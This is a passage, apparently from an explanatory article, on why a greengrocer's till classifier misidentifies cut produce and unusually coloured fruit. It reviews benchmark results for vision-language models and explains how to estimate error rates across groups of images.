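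They are also hard to compare with later figures, because datasets define states differently. Under the rules in *Learning Multiple Object States from Actions via Large Language Models* (2024), a round apple without its skin counts as both "whole" and "peeled", and an apple in two pieces counts as "cut". Jelodar and colleagues allow only one state per image and put a halved potato under "other". In *Human Hands as Probes for Interactive Object Understanding* (2021), Goyal, Modi and colleagues give each of 14,346 kitchen objects ten separate yes-or-no labels, so an apple can be whole, peeled and raw at once.

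Training on web-scale data did not teach models to recognise object states reliably. In *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 25,735 frames from videos in which people change objects, for example by slicing an apple or melting chocolate. For each frame, a model chose among ten descriptions. CLIP chose a description with the right object for 91.8% of the frames, but got both the object and its state right for only 61.4%. When the wrong descriptions included close variants, such as "chocolate that is not melted", it got both right for only 40.8%.

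Cropping the image to the object hardly helped. In a subset of frames that people had checked, a larger image-text model, SigLIP, did better, with 79.1% on the ordinary descriptions and 57.2% on the close variants. The best of three multimodal language models reached 76.7% and 65.6%. Newman and colleagues also plotted CLIP's vectors for the descriptions and found that they clustered by object. The vectors for "whole apple" and "sliced apple" lay close together, which makes it hard for the model to distinguish between the two descriptions whatever the image shows.

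That may not matter to a customer buying apples, since the till only has to identify the product. But the 91.8% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test made the object easy to name. Several of the ten descriptions could mention the right object, and the rest came from a pool that included dirty shoes and raw bacon. It is much easier to tell melted chocolate from a shoe than diced turnip from diced potato.

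Later results on recognising objects' states are mixed. *STATUS Bench* (2025) requires a model to solve three related tasks about an object's state together, and many open-weight models did no better than chance on its combined measure. Further training on 13 million examples raised accuracy to about the level of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model that Google has since replaced. *FoodSense* (2026) reports that the best commercial models in an earlier benchmark, FoodNExTDB, recognised single food products more than 90% of the time but had difficulty with cooking styles.

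### Whole apple, sliced orange, sliced apple

With 40 products and eight states, the shop has up to 320 combinations to photograph. It would need far fewer photos if the model could learn "apple" from whole apples and "sliced" from sliced oranges, and then recognise a sliced apple without being trained on one. Researchers call this compositional recognition.

Cut, peeled and cooked items are hard to recognise because the same state looks different on different objects. Chen and colleagues give the example of a wet road and a wet cat. Similarly, a sliced orange has segments and a ring of peel, whereas a sliced apple has smooth pale flesh and a core. Photographs of whole apples and sliced oranges show no apple flesh, so a model trained only on them has to recognise apple slices by any skin left on the edge.

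A model that identifies both an item and its state can easily get one right and the other wrong, because they depend on different features. In a picture of a sliced apple, parallel cut edges suggest "sliced", while the flesh, seeds and remaining skin suggest "apple". If the only slices in the training set are orange slices, the model also learns to associate cut edges with "orange" and may label the apple a sliced orange. If it relies on the red skin instead, it may label the slices "whole apple", which would still give the right price despite the wrong state.

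To test for this, researchers divide a dataset's combinations into seen ones, which appear in training, and unseen ones, which they keep for the test. The state and the object in an unseen combination each appear in training, but never together. MIT-States, a standard collection of web images, has 115 states and 245 objects, which could form 28,175 combinations. The version that *Self-Attention with State-Object Weighted Combination for Compositional Zero Shot Learning* (2025) describes contains only 1,662 of them. Its training set has 1,262 combinations, and its test set has 400 seen and 400 unseen ones. *Structure-aware Prompt Adaptation from Seen to Unseen for Open-Vocabulary Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) adds harder tests, in which the state, the object or both never appear in training.

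The table gives recent results from Chen and colleagues, who tested a small multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on MIT-States and on C-GQA, a collection of everyday scenes. The model wrote a short description of each image, and a text encoder matched it to the nearest combination on the list. In the columns for combinations, an answer counts as correct only if both the attribute and the object are right. Many of the attributes, such as "dark" and "antique", are not states in the sense used above.

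| | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations | Attribute alone | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, original model | 25.2% | 27.1% | 33.0% | 46.6% |
| MIT-States, after step-by-step training | 27.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% | 49.8% |
| C-GQA, original model | 21.8% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| C-GQA, after step-by-step training | 24.2% | 22.7% | 30.6% | 40.5% |

The figures are low partly because each image has only one official label, so "foggy beach" counts as wrong for a picture labelled "foggy island". Newman and colleagues also warn that MIT-States was built from search engine results with little human checking, which left some labels missing or inaccurate.

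More surprisingly, unseen combinations were about as easy as seen ones, probably because "unseen" only means absent from the benchmark's own training set. Qwen3-VL had already been trained on a huge collection of other images, which presumably included many sliced apples. For a shop that rents such a model, the difficulty of both kinds of combination may therefore matter more than the gap between them.

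The step-by-step training taught the model to name the object, then the attribute, then to reconsider each using the other. On MIT-States, under a stricter scoring method that accepted only exact matches, the model named the object correctly in 35.1% of its first guesses and 41.0% of its final ones. On C-GQA, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 50.2%. Noticing that something is diced may therefore help a model work out what it is, although a second look might have helped even without the attribute. In a comparison without the last stage of training, adding the reconsideration steps raised object accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on MIT-States and 1.5 on C-GQA.

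A model that gets the object wrong is also more likely to get its attribute wrong. When Chen and colleagues named a similar but wrong object in the question, the model's first guess at the attribute was right in 15.4% of cases on MIT-States instead of 21.4%. A shop that wanted to charge more for sliced produce would need the model to identify both the product and its state correctly.

Developers can photograph each combination of ingredient and preparation instead of hoping the classifier will recognise combinations it hasn't seen. *Recognizing Multiple Ingredients in Food Images Using a Single-Ingredient Classification Model* (2024) takes this approach, using a dataset that covers each ingredient across different cutting and cooking methods. A greengrocer sells few things julienned, so probably far fewer than 320 combinations matter there.

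### Chop & Learn

Most of these collections mix food with roads, beds and screws. Saini and colleagues built theirs entirely from fruit and vegetables, so it is the closest match to the greengrocer's problem. Three people cut 20 kinds of produce while four cameras filmed them from different angles against a green screen. The produce appears in eight states: whole, peeled, large pieces, small pieces, thick sticks (baton), thin sticks (julienne), round slices and half-round slices. The collection covers 112 of the 160 possible combinations of produce and state, because some don't occur in practice. An onion cut into sticks, for example, falls apart into its layers.

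A classifier based on CLIP, trained on every combination of object and state, named the object correctly in 87.5% of still photographs and the state in 92.0%. If object and state errors were independent, both answers would be right about 80% of the time.

In Newman and colleagues' test, CLIP without extra training was much better at recognising objects than states, but here states were recognised better than objects. The extra training explains some of this, and so do the states and objects to choose from. The still-image tests left out peeled produce, and the seven remaining states differ in the shape or size of the pieces. But the 20 objects include apple, pear, potato and turnip, which are all pale inside and can look alike once cut.

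Saini and colleagues also gave 30 people a tutorial, then asked them to name the object and its state in 25 images each. About a sixth of the 750 images were real photographs, and the rest came from image generators. People named the object correctly in 73.6% of the real photographs and the state in 84.0%. Because there were so few real photographs, each figure has a margin of error of six to eight percentage points. One generator, Stable Diffusion without extra training, often drew the right object in the wrong state, and people named the object in 81.6% of its images, more often than in the real photographs. Perhaps many of its fruits were whole or nearly so, which would make them easier to recognise. The study makes no closer comparison of whole and cut food. Neither Saini and colleagues nor Newman and colleagues report object accuracy separately for each state, which is the figure a shop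 would find most useful.

#### New combinations, new camera angles

Saini and colleagues measured recognition of unseen object-state combinations only on video. Each clip shows one object changing state, such as a peeled carrot being cut into sticks, and the model has to identify the object and its state at the start and at the end. The researchers kept some end combinations out of the training set and ran three tests. In the first, they chose the unseen combinations at random. In the second, training included the same object in a related cut, so a model could learn from carrot batons before being tested on julienned carrots. In the third, they also took account of related objects, such as broccoli and cauliflower.

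The best model named both the object and its state at the end of the clip in 57.8%, 58.0% and 63.4% of cases, respectively. Its top three guesses included the right answer in 89% to 96% of cases. Surprisingly, it did no better on the start of the clips, where Saini and colleagues had not withheld any combinations.

One explanation is that all three tests also used a camera angle that was absent from training. The paper's appendix examines the two difficulties separately, using a weaker model. This model got the end of the clip right 73.9% of the time when the person doing the cutting was new, 45.3% with new combinations filmed from familiar angles, and 41.4% with a new angle but no withheld combinations. When the combinations and the angle were both new, a very similar model got only 11% to 15% right. An unfamiliar camera angle thus reduced accuracy about as much as an unfamiliar combination,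 and the two together reduced it far more. The shop can easily avoid the camera angle problem by taking its training photographs with the camera above the scale.

Video also helps a model because it can show an apple being cut up, whereas the camera above the scale at the till captures only the pieces. When Saini and colleagues gave the weaker model only the first and last frames of each clip, its accuracy fell from 10.9% to 6.3% in the first test, with similar drops in the others.

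### What a photograph cannot settle

Suppose 100 customers each put a tray of small white cubes on the scale. Sixty trays contain potato and 40 contain turnip, and the photographs look exactly alike. The best a classifier can do is to answer "potato" every time and be wrong 40 times. In general, the lowest possible probability of error for an image x is

1 − maxₖ p(k|x)

where p(k|x) is the true probability that an image like x shows class k. The average of this over all the images in use is known as the Bayes error. A better model or a larger training set can bring a classifier closer to this limit but can't take it below.

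People misidentified about 26% of the objects in *Chop & Learn*, while the classifier was wrong in only 12.5% of cases. If the two sets of photographs were equally hard, the proportion of unrecognisable objects is below 26%. People and the classifier were tested on different samples, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. The classifier may have used real differences that people overlook, such as a slight tint in the flesh. It may also have benefited from the use of four cameras on every object, because some of its test photographs may well have shown the same pieces of fruit as its training photographs. A shop gets different apples every day, so a classifier's error rate on cut produce there could easily be higher than 12.5%.

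Even so, some of the error is almost certainly unavoidable, and the human result is good evidence of this. People know these fruits and vegetables from their own kitchens and had a list of names to choose from, yet they got about a quarter of them wrong. Saini and colleagues also describe the task as intrinsically difficult. These figures don't show how much of the error is unavoidable.

The limit applies to one particular image, so extra evidence can lower it. Sarkar and Kak photographed 331 household objects, from umbrellas to vegetables, and tested models on object states withheld from training. Their best model identified the individual object in 77.6% of cases from one photograph and in 87.8% from several. For the broad category, where all vegetables count as one, the figures were 89.4% and 93.4%. A second camera beside the scale might bring a similar gain, since it could capture a strip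 of skin that the first one misses.

Their training method is also relevant to look-alike products. It repeatedly picked pairs of objects that the model currently treated as similar and trained the model to separate them. In a like-for-like comparison, this raised accuracy on individual objects from 68.7% to 76.6% but did not change accuracy on broad categories. The method can only work where the photographs show some difference between the objects.

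Non-visual evidence can also help. In *Playing with Food* (2021), the sounds a robot recorded while handling food were enough to separate cooked items from raw ones. For produce cut in a greengrocer's shop, there is a simpler solution, because the person who cut it knows what it is and can put a barcode on the tray. The classifier then only has to recognise whole produce and whatever customers have broken, peeled or unwrapped.

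## Why do unfamiliar colours mislead a classifier?

Nearly every tomato in the training set was red, so the classifier learned to expect tomatoes to be red. This kind of learned expectation about an object's colour is called a colour prior. Cutting a tomato changes its outline, surface and colour, but a whole yellow tomato differs from the training examples almost only in colour, and the till may still charge for a lemon.

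Unfamiliar colours can lead to two errors. A model may name the wrong object, as when it takes a yellow tomato for a lemon, or it may give the object's usual colour instead of its actual one, as when it describes a yellow tomato as red. The first error makes the till charge the wrong price. The second does harm only if the shop uses the colour, for example to charge more for yellow tomatoes than red ones. A model can make either error without the other, though studies often treat them as one weakness. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

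### The fruit, the lamp and the camera

A yellow tomato looks yellow because of its skin, but a red tomato can also turn out orange or brown in a photograph because of the lamp above it or the camera's processing. As a simplification, each of a pixel's three values (red, green and blue) is a product:

value = light × reflectance × gain

A camera's value for each colour is light × reflectance × gain, where light is how much of that colour the lamp gives off, reflectance is the share the object reflects, and gain is the factor the camera applies. Suppose a yellow tomato reflects 80% of red light, 65% of green and 10% of blue. Under a white lamp, with all gains at 1, its values are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.10. A warm lamp that gives off 75% as much green as red and 45% as much blue changes them to 0.80, 0.49 and 0.05, which is orange. Gains of 1.33 for green and 2.22 for blue would restore the yellow,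 a correction called white balance.

To choose the gains automatically, the camera has to estimate the colour of the light. A common method assumes that the whole scene would average to grey under white light. When red tomatoes fill most of the view, this method attributes the red to the lamp and reduces the red gain, so the tomatoes look dull and the steel pan of the scale looks greenish-blue.

The lamp and the camera affect the colour of everything in the picture, whereas an unusual variety changes only the fruit, so staff can tell which is responsible by checking the pan. If the pan looks grey as usual and the tomato looks yellow, the tomato is yellow. A shop with a fixed camera can prevent most lighting problems by keeping the same lamps and locking the white balance, but this doesn't prevent errors on tomatoes that really are yellow.

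### Naming the wrong object

A picture in the wrong colour gives a classifier a misleading cue, whereas a grey picture only takes a cue away. Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour from photographs did classifiers little harm, but they tested broad categories, which colour rarely distinguishes.

Suppose a classifier uses shape and stalk to give a photograph of a tomato a score of 3 for "tomato" and 1 for "lemon". Red skin adds 2 to the "tomato" score, and yellow skin adds 3 to the "lemon" score. A red tomato then scores 5 for "tomato" and 1 for "lemon". In greyscale, the scores are 3 and 1, so the model still gives "tomato" a probability of 88%. For a yellow tomato, the scores are 3 and 4, so the model classifies it as a lemon with a probability of 73%. A greyscale test would not reveal this error.

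#### Blue mangoes

The most direct measurement comes from *NEMO* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 450 web photographs of fruit, ten for each of 45 kinds. They then used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make 450 pictures of the same fruits in unnatural colours, such as a blue mango. People checked that each fruit was still recognisable.

Every picture came with three questions. The first asked for the name of the object. The second offered four names, one of them right. The third offered three wrong names and the option "none of them". The team asked each model the last two questions four times, with the options in a different order each time, because some models favour a particular position. They tested the October 2024 versions of 26 multimodal language models. The table shows the accuracy of people and four of the models.

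| | Open question, ordinary fruit | Open question, recoloured fruit | Multiple choice, ordinary fruit | Multiple choice, recoloured fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.6% | 87.3% | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 56.2% | 99.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.4% | 62.2% | 99.2% | 83.6% |
| InternVL2-26B | 79.3% | 53.3% | 96.0% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 42.0% | 24.9% | 77.2% | 43.4% |

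When GPT-4o chose from four names, it got almost every ordinary fruit right but more than a fifth of the recoloured ones wrong. In the third kind of question, none of the three names offered is correct, much like the case of the pomelo, which has no label on the shop's list. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly rejected all three names for 68.3% of the ordinary fruits but only 39.1% of the recoloured ones.

The comparison changes the source of the images as well as the colour, because the ordinary fruits are photographs and the recoloured ones come from an image generator. People also did about ten points worse on the recoloured set, so some of those pictures were probably just hard to recognise. That can't explain the models' whole drop, because GPT-4o's accuracy fell about twice as far as people's on multiple choice and nearly four times as far on the open question. The figures are probably too pessimistic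 for a greengrocer, though, because real produce doesn't include colours as unfamiliar as a blue mango's, and web-scale training sets surely contain some real variants, such as yellow tomatoes.

The models did better on common fruits such as apples and bananas than on clementines, huckleberries and salak (a brown, scaly fruit from Southeast Asia). The new colours widened this gap. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for fruits in unusual shapes and for animals in unusual colours, so the difficulty isn't limited to colour.

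They also report that larger models were not always better. In their main example, the LLaVA-NeXT family, the 72-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on recoloured fruit was 15.2 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter model's. But these two models have different image encoders, which could explain the difference. Three models in the family share an image encoder and have language models of 8, 72 and 110 billion parameters. On recoloured fruit, they scored 43.4%, 49.4% and 52.2% respectively on multiple choice, and about 25% each on the open question. A much larger language model therefore helped somewhat when the model could choose from a list of names, but hardly at all when it had to name the fruit itself.

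#### One picture in ten colours

A fairer way to test colour is to edit the same photograph. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 493 photographs by shifting the hue, which is a colour's position on the colour wheel. Red is at 0°, so a shift of 90° turns it yellowish green, 180° cyan and 270° violet. Greys have no hue, so a greyish mushroom would hardly change.

Each photograph had nine recoloured versions, because each of the three colour shifts was applied separately to the whole image, to the part the question was about, and to the largest unrelated part. Shifting the whole image crudely imitates strange lighting, while shifting only the relevant part is closer to showing an unusual variety of the object. The answers to the questions did not depend on colour, but such questions include more than naming an object, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a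 classifier handles yellow tomatoes.

A model got credit for a photograph only if it answered correctly on the original and on all nine recoloured versions. Among models with up to 30 billion parameters, scores ran from 38.7% for LLaVA-OV-0.5B to 83.0% for InternVL2.5-26B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.4%, but recolouring may have spoiled fewer than a quarter of its answers. If its errors on the ten versions were independent, 97% accuracy on each would produce that score, since 0.97^10 ≈ 0.74. Real errors probably cluster on difficult photographs, which would make the accuracy on each version lower than 97%. The model may also have got some of those photographs wrong before any recolouring.

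Within a model family, larger models did better. InternVL2.5 went from 52.3% with one billion parameters to 69.8% with eight billion and 83.0% with 26 billion. Models were also more robust when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. In a separate task with camouflaged objects, Liang and colleagues found that converting the images to greyscale could raise accuracy, presumably because it removed the misleading colour.

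#### Stripes and chequers

Some colour distortions keep an object's overall colour but break it up locally. In *Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models*, Basoc, Cosma and Radoi (2026) covered images with eight patterns of fine stripes or grids. One pattern, Ostwald Checker, replaces each small patch with black, white and coloured parts that add up to the patch's original colour. From a distance, the parts blend and the picture looks fairly normal. A bag of oranges in a red net is probably the closest example in a greengrocer's shop.

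The team tested nine models, three each from the Gemma 3, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL families, on animals, paintings, landmarks and a general benchmark named MME. On undistorted photographs of 19 common animals, the models were almost perfect when the request listed the names. At the lowest levels of distortion, accuracy fell to around 50%. Accuracy fell further on the other collections, and larger language models were not reliably better.

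For comparison, 61 students identified the distorted animals, with three seconds for each image. They were far more accurate than the models, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the distortion increased. However, the comparison uses the average of all nine models, so the best model may have come closer to the students.

People often squint or step back to make out such pictures, and Basoc and colleagues imitated this with software. Blurring an image, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, averages neighbouring pixels, which mixes the separated colours back together. With Gemma 3 12B, shrinking by a factor of eight raised accuracy by more than 30% at one of the stronger distortions. Shrinking helped with Ostwald Checker and with a pattern with one coloured stripe per patch, but did little or nothing for a pattern of red, green and blue stripes.

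GPT-5 mini did no better when it could write code to edit the images. Basoc and colleagues conclude that the model did not detect when its view of an image was unreliable. It apparently also failed to produce useful edits, because accuracy did not improve even when it was forced to use the editing tool.

Blurring might help with oranges in a net. It is useless for a yellow tomato, which is still yellow after averaging.

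### How a class description carries a colour

An image-text model can associate a class description with a colour that the description doesn't mention. CLIP's text encoder learned the word "strawberry" from the captions of pictures that nearly all showed red fruit, so "a photo of a strawberry" probably matches red strawberries better than white ones.

Adding typical features to a description can make errors on unusually coloured objects more likely. Suppose a photograph of a yellow tomato has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a tomato" and 0.25 to "a photo of a lemon". Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives scores of 26 and 25, so the probability of "tomato" is 73% if these are the only two classes. If changing the descriptions to "a tomato, a round red fruit" and "a lemon, an oval yellow fruit" changes the similarities to 0.24 and 0.26, the probability of "tomato" drops to 12%. The extra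 words would help with red tomatoes and ordinary lemons, so a test on typical produce might well show an improvement.

Leaving out the colour words doesn't remove the bias towards familiar colours. In NEMO, Li and colleagues also tested image encoders without a language model, matching each picture to one of four fruit names with no colour words. Most of the multimodal models did worse than their own encoders on both ordinary and recoloured fruit, so attaching a language model tended to lose information from the encoder. One LLaVA-NeXT model was an exception, getting 72.0% of the recoloured fruits right, slightly more than its encoder, SigLIP. SigLIP therefore got more than a quarter of these fruits wrong, though the generated pictures may account for some of its errors.

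A better remedy is to add "a photo of a yellow tomato" as a second description for the tomato label and use whichever description fits the image better. Averaging the two vectors, the usual practice with several descriptions, would weaken the effect of the yellow one. Lemons will also match the new description better than the old one, because they are yellow, so the shop should test the change on lemons before using it.

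### Naming the usual colour

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset, Visual CounterFact, to test whether models report the colour they expect or the colour in the picture. The dataset starts with objects that have a well-known colour. Some came from a survey in which people listed the typical features of things, and an object qualified if at least 30% of them gave the same colour. GPT-4o suggested colours for other objects, which came from two standard image collections.

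For each object, the researchers retrieved web images on a white background and kept the one that GPT-4o rated best for colour and realism. They chose a new colour from those that another model, LLaVA-Next, ranked least likely for the object, excluding any too close to the original. They then used a segmentation program to mark the object's exact outline and shifted the hue inside it. Texture and shading stayed the same, so a blue strawberry still had its seeds and highlights. The colour part of the dataset has 575 pairs of original and recoloured images.

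Three models, each with about seven billion parameters, answered two questions about the images: "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" For the recoloured strawberry, the right answers are "blue" and "red".

| | "This", ordinary image | "This", recoloured image | "Most", ordinary image | "Most", recoloured image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
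| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

In this test, the models seldom named the usual colour by mistake. Recolouring lowered their accuracy on the first question by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points, and most errors were between neighbouring shades, such as gold and orange. The models far more often made the opposite mistake of giving the colour of the strawberry in the picture when the question was about strawberries in general.

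The images make the task easy because each shows one object on a white background. The question also contains the word "strawberry", so the model doesn't have to recognise the fruit. A model could answer "blue" correctly here and still fail to identify the fruit if the question didn't name it. These results are therefore compatible with the poor ones in NEMO.

#### Where the two colours compete

A multimodal language model processes its input in a few dozen layers, and normally only the last one produces an answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to the earlier layers, to show which colour the model would answer with if processing stopped at each one.

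When the models were shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, the probability of "red" rose in the middle and later layers, but "blue" often overtook it near the end. The lead switched between the two colours at least once in 58% of the images for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. When they were asked the colour of the strawberry in the picture, "blue" was clearly ahead by the middle layers, and "red" rose only briefly later. The colour prior is thus active inside the models, but in these images it rarely determines the answer to a question about what is visible.

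The researchers could also switch the model's answers deliberately. For the same recoloured image, they recorded the model's internal values under the "this" and "most" questions, subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences over the dataset. Adding this average to several middle-to-late layers changed the answer from the usual colour to the visible one in about 92% of the cases they tried. Subtracting it changed the answer from the visible colour back to the usual one in only 46% to 57%.

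In a follow-up, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) explain why the two directions differ. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families, on 469 of the recoloured images. They examined attention heads, the units in each layer that gather information from other parts of the input, such as image patches or words in the question.

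The researchers ran each image twice, once with a question about its visible colour and once with a question about the object's usual colour. They then copied the output of one head from one run into the other to see whether the answer changed. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had a marked effect, most of them in the second half of the network. Setting the output of the most influential heads to zero changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. These models report the visible colour by default, and recalling the usual one depends on a few heads.

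The contrast was weaker in a control experiment where Lietzow and colleagues selected the heads by changing the image instead of the question. Removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour. They also repeated the main experiment on images of objects that were unusual in other ways, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, and found mostly the same heads, though they had only 17 to 33 usable images per model.

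A more serious limitation for understanding the second error is that the analysis includes only images for which the model had answered both questions correctly. If a model answered "red" for a blue strawberry, that image was left out. The experiments therefore explain how models get the visible colour right, but may not explain why they sometimes give the object's usual colour instead.

### Colours that belong to the neighbour

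CLIP is also prone to attaching one object's colour to another, which can produce a wrong colour without any prior. If a customer puts a lemon and an aubergine on the scale together, CLIP turns the whole photograph into a single vector that reflects "lemon", "aubergine", "yellow" and "purple". The description "a purple lemon" fits two of these, and nothing in the similarity score ensures that the purple belongs to the lemon. The colour prior would help here, since it favours a yellow lemon.

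Both causes may contribute to errors on ContraSense, a benchmark of 4,698 multiple-choice questions from *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of scenes that defy expectation, each with at least two kinds of object, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev drew them. Some pictures show objects in unnatural colours, and others show objects of impossible size or in strange places. Five people removed faulty pictures and questions. Each picture has six five-option questions, including one about what an object is and one about its colour.

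The best model, GPT-4.1, scored about 60%, and people scored 96.04%. The benchmark gives credit for a picture only if all six questions about it are answered correctly. If errors on the six questions were independent, GPT-4.1 would have answered about 92% of single questions correctly, and people about 99.3%. The gap would then be 7 percentage points instead of 36, though GPT-4.1 would still make about twelve times as many errors as people.

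The table shows this strict score for ordinary and odd scenes. The last two columns show plain accuracy on questions that Lin and colleagues picked by hand because the answer itself was unexpected.

| | Strict score, ordinary scenes | Strict score, odd scenes | What is the object? | What colour is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.2% | 36.9% | 19.0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 81.0% | 35.9% | 31.7% | 29% |
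| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 81.7% | 37.6% | 34.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0% | 54.0% | 47.6% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.4% | 52.0% | 42.9% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 47.1% | 34.9% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 52.1% | 41.3% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 60.0% | 46.0% | 35% |

The ordinary scenes are generated too, so generated images alone don't explain the low scores on the odd scenes. But the ordinary scenes also had easier questions. One of the six questions was about common sense, and the models answered it correctly more than 95% of the time on average, even when random noise replaced the picture. This exaggerates the drop in scores from ordinary to odd scenes, but it doesn't affect the gap between models and people, because both saw the same odd scenes.

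The scoring may also lower the models' scores somewhat, because the program recorded an A when it found no letter from A to E in an answer. Lin and colleagues report that most models chose A too often and interpret this as a preference for the first option, but some of those As may have been answers the program couldn't read.

The scores in the last two columns look very poor, given that guessing would get 20%, but they are based on few questions. The published percentages are consistent with 63 questions about objects and 100 about colours, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. There is no human score for these questions, which people may also have found harder than the rest.

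The question about the object covers every kind of oddity, so its results don't give an error rate for fruit in unusual colours. For colour, Lin and colleagues suspect that the models either fell back on the usual colour or attached a colour to the wrong object. They don't report which wrong colours the models chose, which would have helped to distinguish the two errors. In Visual CounterFact, where each image shows a single object on a white background, models got more than 80% of the visible colours right. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but models may well attach colours to the wrong object more often in crowded pictures. A shop that needs the colour of a tomato should have customers weigh one product at a time.

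### Should a classifier ignore colour?

If a model relies too much on colour, developers can make colour less useful during training. Colour augmentation randomly changes the hue, saturation or brightness of each training photograph but keeps its label. A tomato may appear red in one round of training, orange in the next and green in a third, so the model has to identify it by shape, stalk and surface. Converting some photographs to greyscale has a similar effect.

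Randomly shifting the hues of training images causes problems for a greengrocer's classifier, because some products differ mainly in colour. A red tomato has a hue of roughly 5° and a yellow one roughly 50°, so they are about 45° apart. A lemon, at about 55°, is only some 30° from a lime, at 85°. Shifts large enough to produce yellow tomatoes will therefore also turn lemons into limes, while leaving them labelled "lemon". Lemons and limes also differ a little in shape and size, but a camera above a scale may not show that well.

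Whether augmentation reduces total errors depends on what the shop sells. Suppose it weighs 10 yellow tomatoes and 50 lemons or limes. Without augmentation, the classifier gets 6 of the tomatoes and 1 of the citrus fruits wrong. With strong augmentation, it gets 1 tomato and 10 citrus fruits wrong. The error rate for yellow tomatoes falls from 60% to 10%, but total errors across the two groups rise from 7 to 11.

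Developers can avoid this by using only colours that each product really has. They could recolour tomatoes yellow, orange and dark purple, and carrots purple and white, but leave lemons and limes unchanged. The editing method of Visual CounterFact would suit this well because it shifts the hue only inside the object's outline. Real photographs are still better where the shop can get them, because yellow varieties often differ from red ones in shape and sheen as well as colour.

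A warmer lamp shifts the colours of lemons, limes and the pan together, so the model can learn to allow for the shift and still tell the two fruits apart. To imitate a change of lamp, developers should multiply the red, green and blue values of the whole photograph by slightly different factors, within the range that the shop's own lamps and camera produce.

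## How is the error rate measured when the images change?

A classifier's overall error rate depends on which images people show it as well as on the classifier itself. If the images fall into groups that don't overlap, the overall error rate is

E = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

where s is a group's share of the images and e is the error rate within that group. Suppose the shop's classifier mislabels 4% of ordinary produce, 40% of cut produce and 45% of produce in unusual colours. The table shows how these rates add up for the developer's test set and for the shop a year later, when it sells trays of sliced vegetables and several new varieties.

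| Group | Error rate | Share of test set | Adds to test error | Share in use | Adds to error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 95% | 3.8 points | 70% | 2.8 points |
| Cut | 40% | 3% | 1.2 points | 20% | 8.0 points |
| Unusual colour | 45% | 2% | 0.9 points | 10% | 4.5 points |
| Overall | | | 5.9% | | 15.3% |

The error rate rises from 5.9% to 15.3% although the classifier has not changed. The mix of images also affects which improvement appears to help most. On the test set, halving the errors on ordinary produce would lower the error rate to 4.0%, while halving the errors on cut produce would lower it only to 5.3%. In the shop, halving the errors on ordinary produce would lower the rate to 13.9%, and halving those on cut produce would lower it to 11.3%. A developer who relied on the test set would therefore work on ordinary produce, even though improving cut produce would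 help the shop more.

The shop can use the formula to predict its error rate for a new mix without running a new test, as long as the rate within each group stays the same. But the rate within a group may change. If the cut produce in the test set was mostly halved melons and the new trays contain diced potato and turnip, the 40% estimate is too low. Splitting "cut" into "halved" and "diced" would help, but each smaller group would then need enough test photographs of its own.

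### How many photographs does a group need?

Suppose the 40% comes from 50 photographs of cut produce, 20 of which the classifier got wrong. Another 50 photographs would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured error rate, n is the number of photographs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. About 95% of intervals made this way contain the true rate. For 20 errors in 50 photographs, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so cut produce could add from 5.5 to 10.8 percentage points to the shop's overall error rate.

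The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but is unreliable when errors are rare. If the classifier makes no errors on 50 photographs, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the error rate is certainly zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%.

To plan a test, the shop can solve the simple formula for the number of photographs. A margin of m requires about z²p(1−p)/m² photographs, so measuring an error rate near 40% to within 5 points takes about 370. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

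Cut produce makes up 3% of the developer's test set, so a random collection with the same mix would need more than 12,000 photographs to include 370 of cut produce. Photographing 370 cut items on purpose, then weighting each group's error rate by its share, takes much less work. With 370 photographs from each of the three groups, the estimated error rate for the shop's current mix would be 15.3%, give or take 1.8 points, provided the shares are accurate.

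These calculations treat each photograph as independent evidence. If the 370 photographs show the same dozen trays from slightly different angles, the true margin of error is far wider than 5 points. The shop needs photographs of different produce, preferably from different days and suppliers.

### The worst group

The worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group:

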